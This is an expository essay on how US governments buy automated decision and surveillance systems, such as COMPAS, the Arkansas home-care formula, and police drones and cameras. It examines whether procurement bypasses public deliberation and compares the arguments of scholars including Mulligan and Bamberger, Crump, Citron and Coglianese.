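# Automated Decision Systems, Government Procurement and Democratic Deliberation

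## How governments buy decision systems and where public debate normally enters

Government agencies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, which tax returns to audit and how long a defendant spends in prison. They mostly buy it from private companies. Wisconsin, for example, bought COMPAS from the Northpointe Corporation. COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and Wisconsin judges could consult the estimate when passing sentence. One defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged his sentence partly because the software took gender into account. The case reached the state's supreme court, but no court could work out how the software used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, looked for evidence that the state had discussed how it should use gender when buying the software, and found none. As far as they could tell, Wisconsin had left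 the choice to the vendor.

COMPAS is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes, recommends or strongly shapes an official decision about people, using either fixed rules or machine learning (patterns that a program extracts from past data). Procurement is how a government acquires goods and services from outside suppliers. How a risk score treats gender is a value choice, a decision that trades one public good or one group's interest against another and that technical facts alone cannot settle. Women reoffend less often than men on average, so a score that ignores gender tends to overstate the danger that women pose, while a score that uses it can rate a man above a woman with the same record. Wisconsin told the court that it compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. Under that method, a raw score that would be ordinary for a man can rate a woman as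 high-risk among women. Statisticians can measure these effects but cannot determine which one a state should accept.

Government agencies usually buy decision systems, partly because the law encourages it. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Provisioning Digital Tools and Systems for Government Use*, report that vendors and consultants on long-term contracts have built and maintained most US federal digital tools for decades. Since 1979 Congress has directed the government's central purchasing agency to get what it needs from private suppliers, and White House guidance lets agencies develop their own products only for "inherently governmental" work. Larger agencies increasingly build some software themselves, but smaller ones often lack the staff to do so.

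### One choice, four routes

If a state wants its judges to see a risk score, someone has to decide how the score treats men and women. The legislature could decide this by statute. A bill is public from the day a member introduces it. A committee will usually hold a hearing where defense lawyers, prosecutors and residents can testify, and then elected members vote. No general law requires legislators to give reasons, although courts demand a justification when a statute treats the sexes differently. Legislators give reasons anyway, because they face opponents in the chamber and an upcoming election. Much of this process is custom, and a legislature in a hurry can skip most of it.

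An agency could instead write a regulation through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which carries legal duties. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) restates them in its *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025): the agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule, lets interested people submit written data, views or arguments, and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. The agency must also respond to significant comments, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program explains in *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), and a court can strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency's reasoning is inadequate. If a defense lawyer commented that the score overstated women's risk, the agency would have to respond, provided the point was significant. The official who signs the rule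 is usually an appointee, whom voters can hold accountable only through the governor or president.

Elected officials regain control at the budget vote, but only over how much is spent. The governor or mayor proposes a budget, the legislature or council normally holds hearings, and members approve or cut the amounts, which officials have to defend. The risk score may be funded under a budget line for the corrections department's computer systems, so a member who reads every page could learn what those systems cost without learning that the score exists, let alone how it treats women.

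In a purchase, agency staff write down what they need, companies submit offers, and a contracting officer picks one. Small purchases, and purchases on a contract that another government has already negotiated, can skip some of the usual steps. Federal agencies post notices of many planned purchases and awards on a public website, SAM.gov, but the notices reveal little about a system's design. Under a rule that federal purchasing officials proposed in June 2026, an award notice would only have to describe the supplies or services and give the contracting office, the winner, the dollar amount and the date, according to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* (2026). The same proposal would let agencies decide whether to announce awards above $5.5 million in press releases and similar announcements, which tend to give more detail. The contracting officer must explain why one offer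 beat another, but mainly to the bidders. Purchasing law does not entitle a resident who writes in to ask how a system treats gender to an answer.

### The exemption for contracts

Federal law deliberately treats regulations and purchases differently. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which created notice and comment, exempts an agency's internal management and staffing from that process, along with anything that concerns "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts" (5 U.S.C. § 553(a)(2)). Jeffrey Lubbers writes in *A Loss for Public Participation* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the drafters saw these as proprietary matters, in which the government acts as an owner or customer, and thought the public had little interest in them.

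In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, urged Congress to repeal the exemption that lets agencies make rules about contracts, grants and benefits without public notice and comment. It urged agencies to stop using the exemption if Congress did not repeal it. Congress left it in place, but many agencies gave it up, including HHS and the departments of Defense and Labor.

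Several agencies have since withdrawn their commitments to notice and comment. The Department of Agriculture did so in 2013, after receiving two comments, both opposed. The Department of Health and Human Services followed in March 2025, saying its old policy reduced efficiency and flexibility, and the Department of Labor did the same that year. The Small Business Administration followed on August 31, 2026. Tompkins, Freund and colleagues (2026) note in *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice and Comment Procedures* that the agency expects to save $32,340 a year and took no public comment on the change.

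These reversals have a limited effect on software purchases, because the old waivers covered *rules* about contracts, and an agency does not ordinarily issue a rule when it signs a single contract. Even in 1995, HHS would not have had to consult the public before buying a particular piece of software.

But the exemption also covers benefits, so for many federal benefit programs, issuing a regulation might not bring a public comment period any more than buying a system does. Anyone who claims that a purchase displaced public debate therefore has to show that a regulation would have allowed for one. Lubbers counts 37 rules on the fall 2024 agenda of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and thinks HHS could now arguably issue most of them without comment, although a separate statute still guarantees a comment period for Medicare rules.

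The exemption also has a limit for purchasing rules. The U.S. Code section *Publication of proposed regulations* generally requires agencies to publish a procurement regulation on spending appropriated funds for comment at least 60 days before it takes effect, if it has a significant effect outside the agency or imposes significant costs on contractors. The public can therefore comment on the purchasing rules, though not on what the government buys. Agencies can sometimes start using new rules before the public comments on them. They began working under rewritten federal purchasing rules in 2025 through temporary "deviations", and the formal proposals opened for comment in June 2026.

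Section 553 binds only federal agencies, so it did not apply to Wisconsin's purchase. States have their own administrative procedure acts, which often have a similar exemption for internal management and mostly do not cover city agencies.

### What purchasing law protects

Purchasing law has good purposes of its own, including preventing officials from giving contracts to friends and relatives. The American Bar Association's *Competition Principles Recommendation and Report* (1998) describes a long history of competition requirements in all 50 states, many local governments and the federal government, and treats competition as essential to the integrity of the system. The federal *Statement of guiding principles for the Federal Acquisition System* sets the goal of delivering the best value, on time, to "the customer", which in the COMPAS case would be the court system, not the defendant.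 The White House budget office, OMB (2026), quotes its procurement chief as saying that purchasing should be judged by whether agencies "deliver capability faster, attract stronger competition, and get better value" for the taxpayer.

Mulligan and Bamberger cite a list of nine goals for procurement systems: competition, integrity, transparency, efficiency, value for money, customer satisfaction, uniform rules, risk avoidance and wealth distribution. The list doesn't include giving the public a say in what the product does. The federal principles do mention "fulfilling public policy objectives", and an agency that cared about gender in risk scores could write a requirement about it into its request for bids, but general purchasing law doesn't oblige it to.

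The right to challenge a purchase follows the same purposes. The leading recent decision, *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025), concerns AI and comes from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears federal contract disputes. An intelligence agency had hired a contractor, CACI, to supply image-analysis software and a repository for the data. Percipient made image-analysis software but could not supply the repository, so it did not bid. It sued two years after the award, arguing that the agency had ignored a law that favors commercial products. The court threw the case out by seven votes to four, holding that only "an actual or prospective bidder or offeror" with a direct economic interest in the award may sue, whatever law the agency may have broken.

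According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025), the four dissenters would have allowed a challenge by anyone whose direct economic interest was affected by the alleged violation. That test would have let Percipient sue, but it would do little for a person who objects to what the software does with images of their street. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*).

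In 1940 the Supreme Court wanted the executive to be free to buy without lawsuits from would-be sellers. In 1956 the Court of Claims, a forerunner of the Federal Circuit, acknowledged the settled view that purchasing statutes existed for the public's benefit, so that "it is only the public who has a cause for complaint". It still let the bidder sue, reasoning that a government that asks for bids implicitly promises to consider them honestly. Later courts expanded bidders' ability to sue, and in 1984 Congress wrote the definition of "interested party" that the Federal Circuit applied to Percipient. The public, whom the purchasing statutes were supposedly meant to benefit, never got a forum equivalent to the one bidders have.

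There are sensible reasons to let only bidders sue over a government purchase. A losing bidder knows the market, has money at stake and wants something a court can order, such as a new competition. If anyone could sue over any purchase, agencies would struggle to buy even routine supplies. But bidders sue over their own concerns. A company that lost the COMPAS contract would argue that its product was better or cheaper, and would have no obvious reason to complain that Wisconsin never discussed gender.

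Other people can sometimes go to court. Many states let taxpayers sue over unlawful spending, but they have to show that the spending broke a law, and a bad value choice may be legal. People affected by a system can challenge its use, but only after it is in operation. By the time Loomis did so, Wisconsin had applied COMPAS in thousands of cases.

### What counts as deliberation

"Deliberation" here means that officials give their reasons in public, people can object before the decision takes effect, and voters can remove the person who decides. Private discussion between officials does not count, however careful it is. Mulligan and Bamberger ask for much the same when a system contains policy choices. They want public involvement, political accountability and reasoned justification informed by expertise.

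No route guarantees that all three conditions for deliberation are met. A legislature can pass a bill overnight, and an appointed official can run an exemplary comment process. An elected sheriff who quietly buys a risk score meets only the condition about voters. Deliberation also doesn't require that the objectors win. A state that heard and answered every argument about gender, then bought COMPAS unchanged, would have deliberated.

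People who complain that a purchase escaped debate may mean any of three failures. The simplest is that neither the public nor officials knew a choice had been made, so the public could not object to it and officials could not give reasons for it. This seems to have happened when Wisconsin bought COMPAS. The vendor had made a choice about gender, and Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that the government was ever fully aware of it.

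In other cases people know about a decision but have no say in it. The Small Business Administration published its 2026 rule and put it into effect the same day. A purchase can likewise be announced on a public website without a hearing, vote or comment period. More publicity would change little in these cases, unless perhaps it embarrassed the officials involved.

People can also have a say but lack the relevant facts. Loomis had lawyers and an appeal, but nobody in the courtroom could establish how the software used gender. A city council can face the same problem if it holds a full public hearing on a product whose vendor will not explain how it works.

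Each failure needs a different remedy. A public register tells people which systems exist, a required vote gives them a say, and a legal or contractual duty to disclose how the product works gives them the facts. A council that gets a vote without disclosure will have to rely on the vendor's sales material.

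## The case that buying software makes policy without debate

In 2008 Seattle's city council let its police chief accept about $3.6 million from the US Department of Homeland Security to train emergency crews for terrorist attacks. In 2010 the police spent about $82,500 of the money on a surveillance drone. Council members learned about the drone from the news in 2012. One of them, Nick Licata, recalled that when they asked where it had come from, someone answered, "oh, you approved it two years ago".

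In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, Crump (2016) uses this story and others from Oakland and San Diego to argue that police departments make public policy when they buy equipment. For every surveillance tool, someone has to decide what data it collects, how long the police keep them, who can see them and for what purpose. If elected officials don't make these decisions before the purchase, the police make them afterwards by using the tool.

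Most of the equipment Crump describes, including drones, makes no decisions about people and so isn't an automated decision system. San Diego's facial recognition comes closest. But the police acquired all of it under purchasing rules, as other agencies do with risk scores and benefits software, and the cities' meeting records make it unusually easy to see who knew what.

### Seattle, Oakland and San Diego

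Seattle's drone weighed just over two pounds, flew for about ten minutes and was too loud to follow anyone unnoticed. Crump doubts that it threatened civil liberties or would have helped the police much. People were angry about how the city got it, because the ordinance accepting the grant mentioned training but not a drone. The police chief called the drone "merely an expansion" of ordinary patrol work and promised to write rules for its use, but said nothing about a council vote on them. Some residents pointed out that the police could rewrite the rules at any time. The mayor ended the program in February 2013.

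At the same committee meeting in May 2012 where council members complained about the drone, the police asked to accept nearly $5 million in federal port-security money for a wireless network and thirty cameras, which they said would watch port facilities and the shoreline. The council held a hearing and agreed unanimously, but on an incomplete description. The police had not mentioned that some cameras would cover downtown streets where many people lived and there were no port facilities. Reporters later found that the network could also track anyone carrying a device with wi-fi. Bruce Harrell, who chaired the committee and usually supported the police, complained that oversight was "not a twenty questions game".

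Oakland's staff were more open, telling the council in 2009 that they wanted to link existing cameras and sensors around the port and "ultimately establish a citywide system". An officer who saw something suspicious on one of the cameras could then quickly check which license plates had passed nearby. In July 2010 staff asked the council's public safety committee to accept $2.9 million in federal money for this hub, the Domain Awareness Center. No member asked a question, no resident spoke, and the committee approved the request in under two minutes. The full council then passed it as one of 65 items on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial matters that members approve with a single vote.

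Staff returned in 2013 to request up to $2 million more to add sources such as school and highway cameras. Council member Dan Kalb asked whether all the cameras were on port property. The city's emergency manager replied that the center would also integrate existing city cameras. Kalb then asked whether that meant only cameras near the port, got no direct answer, and voted yes with the rest of the committee. By then Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency had made surveillance a national controversy, and residents began to object. One meeting in March 2014 drew 149 requests to speak, and a closely divided council restricted the center to the port.

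San Diego's police got facial recognition from an agency that few residents had heard of. The Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS) shares data among 82 law enforcement agencies and belongs to a regional planning body that mostly deals with transportation and housing. ARJIS won a $418,000 grant from the US Department of Justice in 2007 and apparently began using its system in 2011. An officer photographs someone with a tablet, and within fifteen seconds the software returns up to ten possible matches from a database of booking photos. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the Center for Investigative Reporting publicized the program in November 2013, when 25 agencies were using it.

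Law enforcement officials held nine of the fifteen votes on the committee that oversaw ARJIS, and a subcommittee of police chiefs, sheriffs and other law enforcement officials held the real power. Ron Roberts, an elected member of the planning body's board, said it "would have been impossible to know what was going on" from the budgets the board saw.

San Diego also shows how a product setting can restrict officials as a regulation would. At first, ARJIS had no written use policy for facial recognition, and the main limit on officers was the set of photographs that the software searched. ARJIS used only booking photos, although it could have built a tool that searched the state's driver's license photos and identified many more people. Crump thinks this design protected privacy, but an internal review in 2014 found that the agency's procedures did not ensure that elected board members could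 weigh in on such questions.

None of these purchases was completely secret. A Seattle newspaper had written about the drone weeks before the council noticed it, Oakland's request was on a public agenda, and San Diego's committee had discussed facial recognition at an open meeting ten months before the news broke. Apart from the misleading account of Seattle's cameras, the records suggest that elected officials missed these decisions mostly because nobody pointed them out or because the officials didn't understand what they heard, so publishing more documents might not have helped.

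Crump chose these cities because a news outlet or nonprofit had found the police acquiring technology without consulting anyone, and because good records existed. She warns that cases chosen this way can't support causal claims. They show how a purchase can get past elected officials, but not how often that happens.

### How grants weaken the budget vote

Crump thinks the problem is widespread mainly because of the scale of federal funding. The budget is normally a city council's strongest means of controlling its police. Equipment that the city pays for has to compete with libraries and road repairs for money, so someone is likely to ask what it does. A federal grant removes much of that competition, because turning it down frees no money for anything else. Ed Murray, who became Seattle's mayor in 2014, said of federal funds that "we go after the money, maybe without thinking through" whether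 the city wants the equipment.

Outside money can even let an agency bypass a council that has already objected. Before 2008, Seattle's council had barred the use of certain funds for cameras in parks. The police found other funding, installed three cameras in a park and didn't tell the council.

Crump totals the largest federal programs that police could draw on:

| Program | Purpose | Period | Amount |
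|---|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Program | Preparing states for terrorism and other threats | 2003–2014 | $9.9 billion |
| Urban Areas Security Initiative | The same, for high-risk cities | 2003–2014 | $8.4 billion |
| Justice Assistance Grants | State and local criminal justice | 2003–2014 | nearly $3.8 billion |
| Port Security Grant Program | Protecting ports | from 2002 | nearly $2.9 billion |
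| Operation Stonegarden | Border security | 2008–2014 | $361 million |

These amounts total about $25 billion, but they also cover training, weapons and much else, and few programs record how much goes to surveillance. Justice Assistance Grants are an exception. In the 2012 program year, 113 state and local governments used the grants to buy license-plate readers, and 371 to buy video observation equipment.

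No statute or regulation governing the grants in the three cases required a local elected official to take part in the purchase. A 2014 White House review of police equipment found that local elected officials were "frequently not involved" in deciding what their police acquired. The federal government also did not require anyone to write a use policy, and grants made it unclear who should write one. In San Diego, the federal government paid for the software, a regional agency developed the system and local police used it, so each could assume that another was responsible for the rules.

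### Why a setting can count as policy

Crump mostly describes tools that arrived without rules for their use, while Mulligan and Bamberger write about software that has rules built into it. They argue that federal courts already have tests for when an agency's internal rule is important enough to need a public process, and that many software design choices meet those tests.

Their closest precedent is *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1974. The parole board had issued a table, in effect a risk score on paper, showing how many months a prisoner should expect to serve. It combined six levels of offense severity with four bands of a "salient factor score", which officials calculated from fixed criteria. The board said the table was only general guidance. The court called the calculation "a purely mechanical operation" and held that the public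 should have had a chance to comment, because the table would in practice shape the board's decisions.

Two later cases concern single numbers. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the same court treated the Food and Drug Administration's limits on contaminants in food as binding rules, although the agency called them nonbinding, because such precise limits restricted what its officials could decide. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a regulation required "appropriate" fences around dangerous animals, and the department specified in an internal memo that the fences must be eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner objected that this height could not be derived by interpreting the word "appropriate." Someone has to choose the number, which is the kind of choice legislatures make.

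Mulligan and Bamberger use these cases to identify two signs that a design choice is policy. The choice limits what the agency and its staff can decide later, and it reflects a value judgment that neither the statute nor technical knowledge dictates. The cutoff between "medium" and "high" risk in sentencing software has both signs. Software that protects an agency's network or manages its supplies usually has neither, so they don't ask agencies to treat every software purchase as lawmaking.

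An agency that makes policy has to give reasons for it, because courts can strike down "arbitrary and capricious" actions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and rationally connected the facts to its decision, not whether they would have made the same choice. They consider only the reasons the agency relied on at the time.

Courts already apply this test to the kinds of technical choice that go into decision software. In 1990 an appeals court sent a decision about carbon monoxide monitors back to the federal mine safety agency because the agency had analyzed false negatives but ignored false positives. In 2007 another panel faulted the trucking regulator for not disclosing the method behind its model of crash risk from tired drivers. A government that buys a risk score without asking how it balances false positives against false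 negatives cannot explain that choice to a judge. Mulligan and Bamberger conclude that the government's reliance on such software should be open to legal challenge.

The federal exemption for contracts doesn't defeat this argument. It excuses agencies from notice and comment, but the arbitrary-and-capricious test comes from a different section of the act, and Mulligan and Bamberger accept that an agency could give its reasons through some other process. Their argument therefore doesn't require a court to treat signing a contract as issuing a regulation, but it does require courts to extend the precedents, because federal agencies wrote the numbers themselves in *Pickus*, *Young* and *Hoctor*. A city police department that adopts a vendor's default setting hasn't written the number itself, and the federal act doesn't bind it.

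Explaining how software works would not satisfy the test either. An engineer might be able to show exactly which answers gave a defendant a high score, but a judge would still need to know why the state chose to count those answers and why it put the cutoff where it did. Software trained on past decisions makes this harder, because it learns to predict what officials decided without learning their reasons.

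Mulligan and Bamberger also want the public to see that there was a choice to make, which they call "political visibility". The agency would have to announce that it faced a value choice, describe the options and say how it decided. Otherwise, they argue, people come to see the software's settings as simply how the technology works. Releasing the source code wouldn't be enough, because a resident could read every line without realizing that a cutoff depends on how many false alarms someone thought acceptable.

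The Taxpayer Advocate, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers' interests, reviews written instructions to staff for errors and possible harm to taxpayers before they take effect. It asked for the same review of policies embedded in the agency's automated systems, but the IRS turned it down.

A public decision made before the purchase may also go out of date. Some systems keep learning from new data, so the policies in them can change after people stop paying attention. Others stay fixed while the agency's views change. Mulligan and Bamberger propose "contestable design", meaning software that shows staff its value-laden features and settings and lets them keep questioning and adjusting it. A contestable risk score might display the cutoff for "high" and let the agency move it, while an ordinary product would show only the word "high".

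### When code changes a rule that already exists

Software was altering public policy before agencies used machine learning. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) looked mainly at older systems, including ones that applied written rules about food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Under American law, people traditionally get a hearing when an agency decides their own case and a public process when it makes rules for everyone. Citron argues that automated systems decide individual cases and make rules at the same time, without the safeguards for either. When a programmer mistranslates a rule into code, the mistake becomes a new rule, which the system applies to everyone it covers.

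Food stamps show how software could change policy without debate. Federal law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions, some of which refer to further exceptions. A programmer who finds this confusing might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. People who qualified for an exception would then lose their food stamps, even though nobody had voted to abolish the exceptions. Citron describes this as a temptation programmers face and does not report finding the error in a particular system.

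Benefits software has left out people whom the law covered. In 2005 Florida required people to apply for public assistance online, but the form's menu had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, even though state law entitled those relatives to apply. Caseworkers couldn't override the form, and Florida fixed it only after a lawsuit. A similar menu in New York City's benefits system omitted "battered qualifying alien", a category of immigrants eligible for food stamps, and in 2006 a federal judge ordered the city to correct it.

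Colorado's benefits system made errors on a much larger scale, issuing hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions about Medicaid, food stamps and welfare after its launch in September 2004. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system the following year and attributed its incorrect rules partly to programmers who had misinterpreted policy. A private company, EDS, had built the engine that ran the system, but the state's own programmers had written the benefits rules into it. Colorado's experience therefore counts against the idea that governments could solve the problem by building more software themselves.

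These errors displace public debate in a different way from Wisconsin's purchase of COMPAS. Florida's legislature had already decided that relatives could apply, and the software overrode that decision. The remedy was to test the form against the law and correct it, which required no new debate. Wisconsin had made no earlier decision about gender in risk scores, so testing the software could not have settled whether the scores should take gender into account.

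Code can also influence which rules an agency adopts. Citron cites a legal-services worker in Massachusetts who said that technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be hard or expensive to automate. The public would probably never hear about the policies that officials dropped, even though it might be able to comment on the one they kept.

Individual appeals are a poor way to catch any of this. Citron argues that hearing officers tend to assume the computer is right. A claimant could bring in an expert to explain the software's errors, but courts weigh the cost of extra procedures against their benefit, and Citron expects them to find expert testimony too expensive for a single case.

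### The Arkansas home-care cases

Lawsuits over home care in Arkansas tested whether a state has to involve the public before it adopts an algorithm. Nurses working for the state's Department of Human Services used to decide how many hours of help disabled Medicaid recipients received with tasks such as dressing and bathing. In 2016 the department replaced the nurses' discretion with a formula. A group of recipients with severe physical disabilities sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by 43 percent on average.

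In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order blocking the new system. The trial judge had found that the recipients were likely to win, but the justices didn't finally decide whether the department had adopted the formula lawfully.

On May 14, 2018, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had failed to give adequate public notice before adopting the rules that allowed it to use the formula, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). He barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted such rules.

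Griffen's ruling supports an important part of Mulligan and Bamberger's argument. He ruled that a formula for dividing up care needed a public rulemaking process, much as the court in *Pickus* had ruled for the parole table. The public had never commented on the nurses' decisions either, but those were thousands of separate judgments about individual patients. By replacing them with one formula, the department created a single policy that people could have debated. However, Griffen faulted the way the department adopted the formula. He didn't hold that a government must consult the public before it buys software, and his finding about notice left open whether the formula was fair.

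The department responded with an emergency rule. Arkansas law allows such rules without public notice in some circumstances, including "imminent peril to the public health, safety or welfare". The Legislative Council, a committee of state legislators, approved the department's rule the same week. The Arkansas Secretary of State's *Arkansas Administrative Rules* list it under May 18, four days after the ruling. The following week, Griffen found the department in contempt for violating his order (Davis, *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*).

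The department did have a practical problem. Officials said Griffen's rulings, combined with federal guidance, left them no way to enroll people or regularly reassess the 8,800 already in the program. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported a backlog of 870 applications and 1,360 overdue or upcoming annual assessments, and delay could hurt the people the lawsuit was meant to protect.

In 2019 the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. Griffen had told the department to adopt a proper rule, and the majority held that it "did just that" by issuing the emergency rule, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state had therefore satisfied an order about inadequate public notice even though the emergency rule didn't require any. Elected legislators had approved the formula, unlike COMPAS in Wisconsin, but the people whose hours it cut had no right to comment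 first.

A stricter notice requirement would have fixed that, but it would not have answered a deeper objection to automated government. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), Citron and the legal scholar Ryan Calo argue that too much of the debate concerns how automation can comply with existing legal duties such as due process. They write that legislatures give agencies power because agencies can respond expertly and flexibly as conditions change. An agency that replaces its experts with software it can't explain weakens the reason for giving it that power. On this view, publishing the formula and taking comments for months would not have been enough if nobody at the Arkansas department could say why one patient got fewer hours than another.

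## The case that ordinary government oversight is enough

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is much less worried about automated government than Citron and Calo. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) reviewed the main requirements of US constitutional and administrative law and concluded that agencies could meet them while using machine learning. Legislatures have always left details to agencies, whose heads answer to elected officials, and Coglianese and Lehr see software as another tool for working out those details.

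Other people think ordinary oversight is enough for different reasons. Some point to the flaws of the officials software replaces, or say that an elected mayor should answer for a city's technology. Others object to the cost of extra review, or doubt that more public participation makes a decision more democratic.

### Leaving details to agencies

Congress can give some of its lawmaking power to an agency, but it has to supply "an intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Courts apply this test loosely and have upheld laws that gave an agency little more guidance than to act in the "public interest". A machine-learning program needs more precise instructions in the form of an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximize or minimize. Coglianese and Lehr reason that if courts accept a goal as vague as the public interest, they should accept one that officials have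 written as a formula.

Courts are stricter about giving power to private companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Coglianese and Lehr think the problem is that companies have their own interests, whereas an algorithm optimizes for whatever goal officials set. Officials can also reject its results, change its settings or turn it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the algorithm to a thermometer that food regulators use to work out how cold to keep fish.

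One of their precedents is *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), in which an appeals court let the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company, Arbitron, to measure local radio markets. The commission used the measurements to limit how many stations one owner could have. The court saw no improper delegation, because the commission still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

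A vendor that sets the cutoff between "medium" and "high" risk does more than a thermometer, which doesn't decide how warm is too warm, and more than Arbitron did. Coglianese and Lehr's argument holds "as long as this specification is done by authorized government officials", so a lot depends on whether officials actually choose the goals and cutoffs in the software they buy.

Mulligan and Bamberger say that agencies mostly don't know how their algorithms were designed. They cite a study by the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its developers made it. Some of the others may have known more than they released, since most of the courts that received requests claimed to be exempt. In most instances,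 though, the documents showed that the agency had no access to the algorithm or the model's design. Voters can still blame a governor for buying such a system, but the governor can't have chosen settings that nobody in the government had seen.

Coglianese and Lehr share some of this concern. They warn that junior analysts might make important choices about an algorithm without realizing it, while their superiors don't understand the system well enough to notice. One such choice is how many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative. Coglianese and Lehr ask who should have the power to turn a moral judgment into a ratio like this, and whether agencies should involve the public, but they don't settle either question.

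They also expect people to keep making the most consequential regulatory decisions, because these involve too many value judgments to write down as a formula. Software would then do the routine work, though COMPAS suggests that routine work can involve value judgments too.

### Using the contract to keep control

Most agencies can't build this software themselves, so Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, propose that agencies control it through the purchase contract. A procurement officer can add terms without waiting for a legislature and can fit them to the particular system. The contract could require the vendor to state what the software is for, what problems it might cause and how the vendor will manage them. Auditors could then check the vendor's work against those statements once or twice a year. The contract could also forbid the vendor to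 predict things about people that the agency doesn't need to know, such as whether someone is pregnant.

Coglianese and Lampmann fear that general laws would be too blunt. They cite a 2017 New York City bill that would have made vendors publish the source code of every algorithm they built for the city. Companies objected that this would hurt their competitive position, and policy experts warned that people could use the code to cheat the benefits system. A spokesperson for the mayor said the requirement would stop other companies from ever doing business with the city.

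Coglianese and Lampmann still want officials to hear from the public before settling value choices, and they write that data scientists cannot decide by themselves how to trade accuracy against equity. A contract could require the vendor to help with a notice-and-comment process on the main design choices, a citizens' jury in which randomly selected residents question experts and make recommendations, or both. Boston did neither when it used AI to redraw its school bus schedules, and parents were furious with the result. Coglianese and Lampmann think the city should have held listening sessions with parents and students and written the technologists' attendance into the contract.

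Coglianese and Lampmann are fairly close to Mulligan and Bamberger on public involvement, differing mainly in that they would leave each agency to arrange it. Their proposal works only if agencies ask for the necessary contract terms and enforce them. An agency without the staff to build software may not know what to demand from a vendor, and no general rule requires it to try. Coglianese and Lampmann themselves warn that vendors might comply only superficially, and that auditors have a reason to be lenient with the companies that pay them.

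### The officials whom software replaces

In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai, a judicial law clerk, argue that agencies should compare software with the officials it would replace, not with a perfect decision-maker. Officials get tired, forget things, can keep only a handful of variables in mind at once, and have racial and gender biases they may not be aware of. Nobody can inspect an official's brain to find out how it reached a decision, and the public never voted on the habits that officials, such as the nurses in Arkansas, bring to their work.

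Relying on people can also be slow. In early 2022 the Internal Revenue Service estimated that it had as many as 35 million unprocessed tax returns from the previous year, and it planned to hire up to 10,000 people to process them. Coglianese and Lai think software could clear backlogs like this one and make decisions more consistent.

Coglianese (2021) suggests in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible use of machine learning might serve democratic accountability better than current practice does. One reason to believe this is that software can require an agency to put a number on how much it worries about fraud compared with turning away eligible people. A caseworker who worries more about fraud may never say so, or even know it.

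There is also good reason to involve the public, because people can comment on a numerical cutoff, as they could have on the Arkansas formula. A harsh cutoff can also do more harm than a harsh caseworker, because it affects everyone who applies rather than only the people whose cases that caseworker handles.

The software also has to do better than officials, and someone has to check that it does. Coglianese and Lai say that agencies need clear goals, up-to-date data and evidence that a system improves on what they had before. Mulligan and Bamberger report that most agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study had no record of what problem the software was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. Those agencies couldn't have shown that the software did better than their staff.

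Even if COMPAS predicted new crimes better than judges do, Wisconsin would still have to decide questions such as how the software should treat gender. The argument also applies poorly to surveillance equipment, much of which doesn't replace anyone's judgment. A license-plate reader, a camera system that records passing vehicles' plates and lets police search them, collects far more than an officer with a notebook could, so the alternative to buying one is usually to go without the records.

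### The mayor's responsibility in St. Louis

St. Louis spent years arguing about whether its mayor or its legislators should control police surveillance. Members of the Board of Aldermen, the city's legislature, wanted a surveillance technology ordinance. Such laws require public review, and usually a vote of the elected council, before an agency acquires or uses surveillance technology. *Four Obstacles to Local Surveillance Ordinances* (Fidler and Liu, 2020) recounts that in 2019 the office of Mayor Lyda Krewson surprised the bill's sponsors by proposing an executive order instead. The office said accountability for the technology "needs to rest firmly on the Mayor" and accused the board of more or less duplicating existing laws.

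The mayor's office had a point about responsibility. A mayor runs the city's departments and faces voters citywide, so residents know whom to blame if something goes wrong. When a board approves a purchase, each member can blame the others, and the police can say the board agreed.

But residents can only judge a mayor on surveillance if they know what technology the city has. The aldermen had ordered Krewson's administration to report by September 16, 2019, on the types of surveillance technology it used. The report was overdue, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *St. Louis Mayor Krewson and aldermen eye surveillance policies*. The city's chief technology officer said the administration had gone "a step further" by drafting a privacy policy. Fidler and Liu found that the mayor's office delayed the bill by at least six months because it was slow to answer the board's requests for information.

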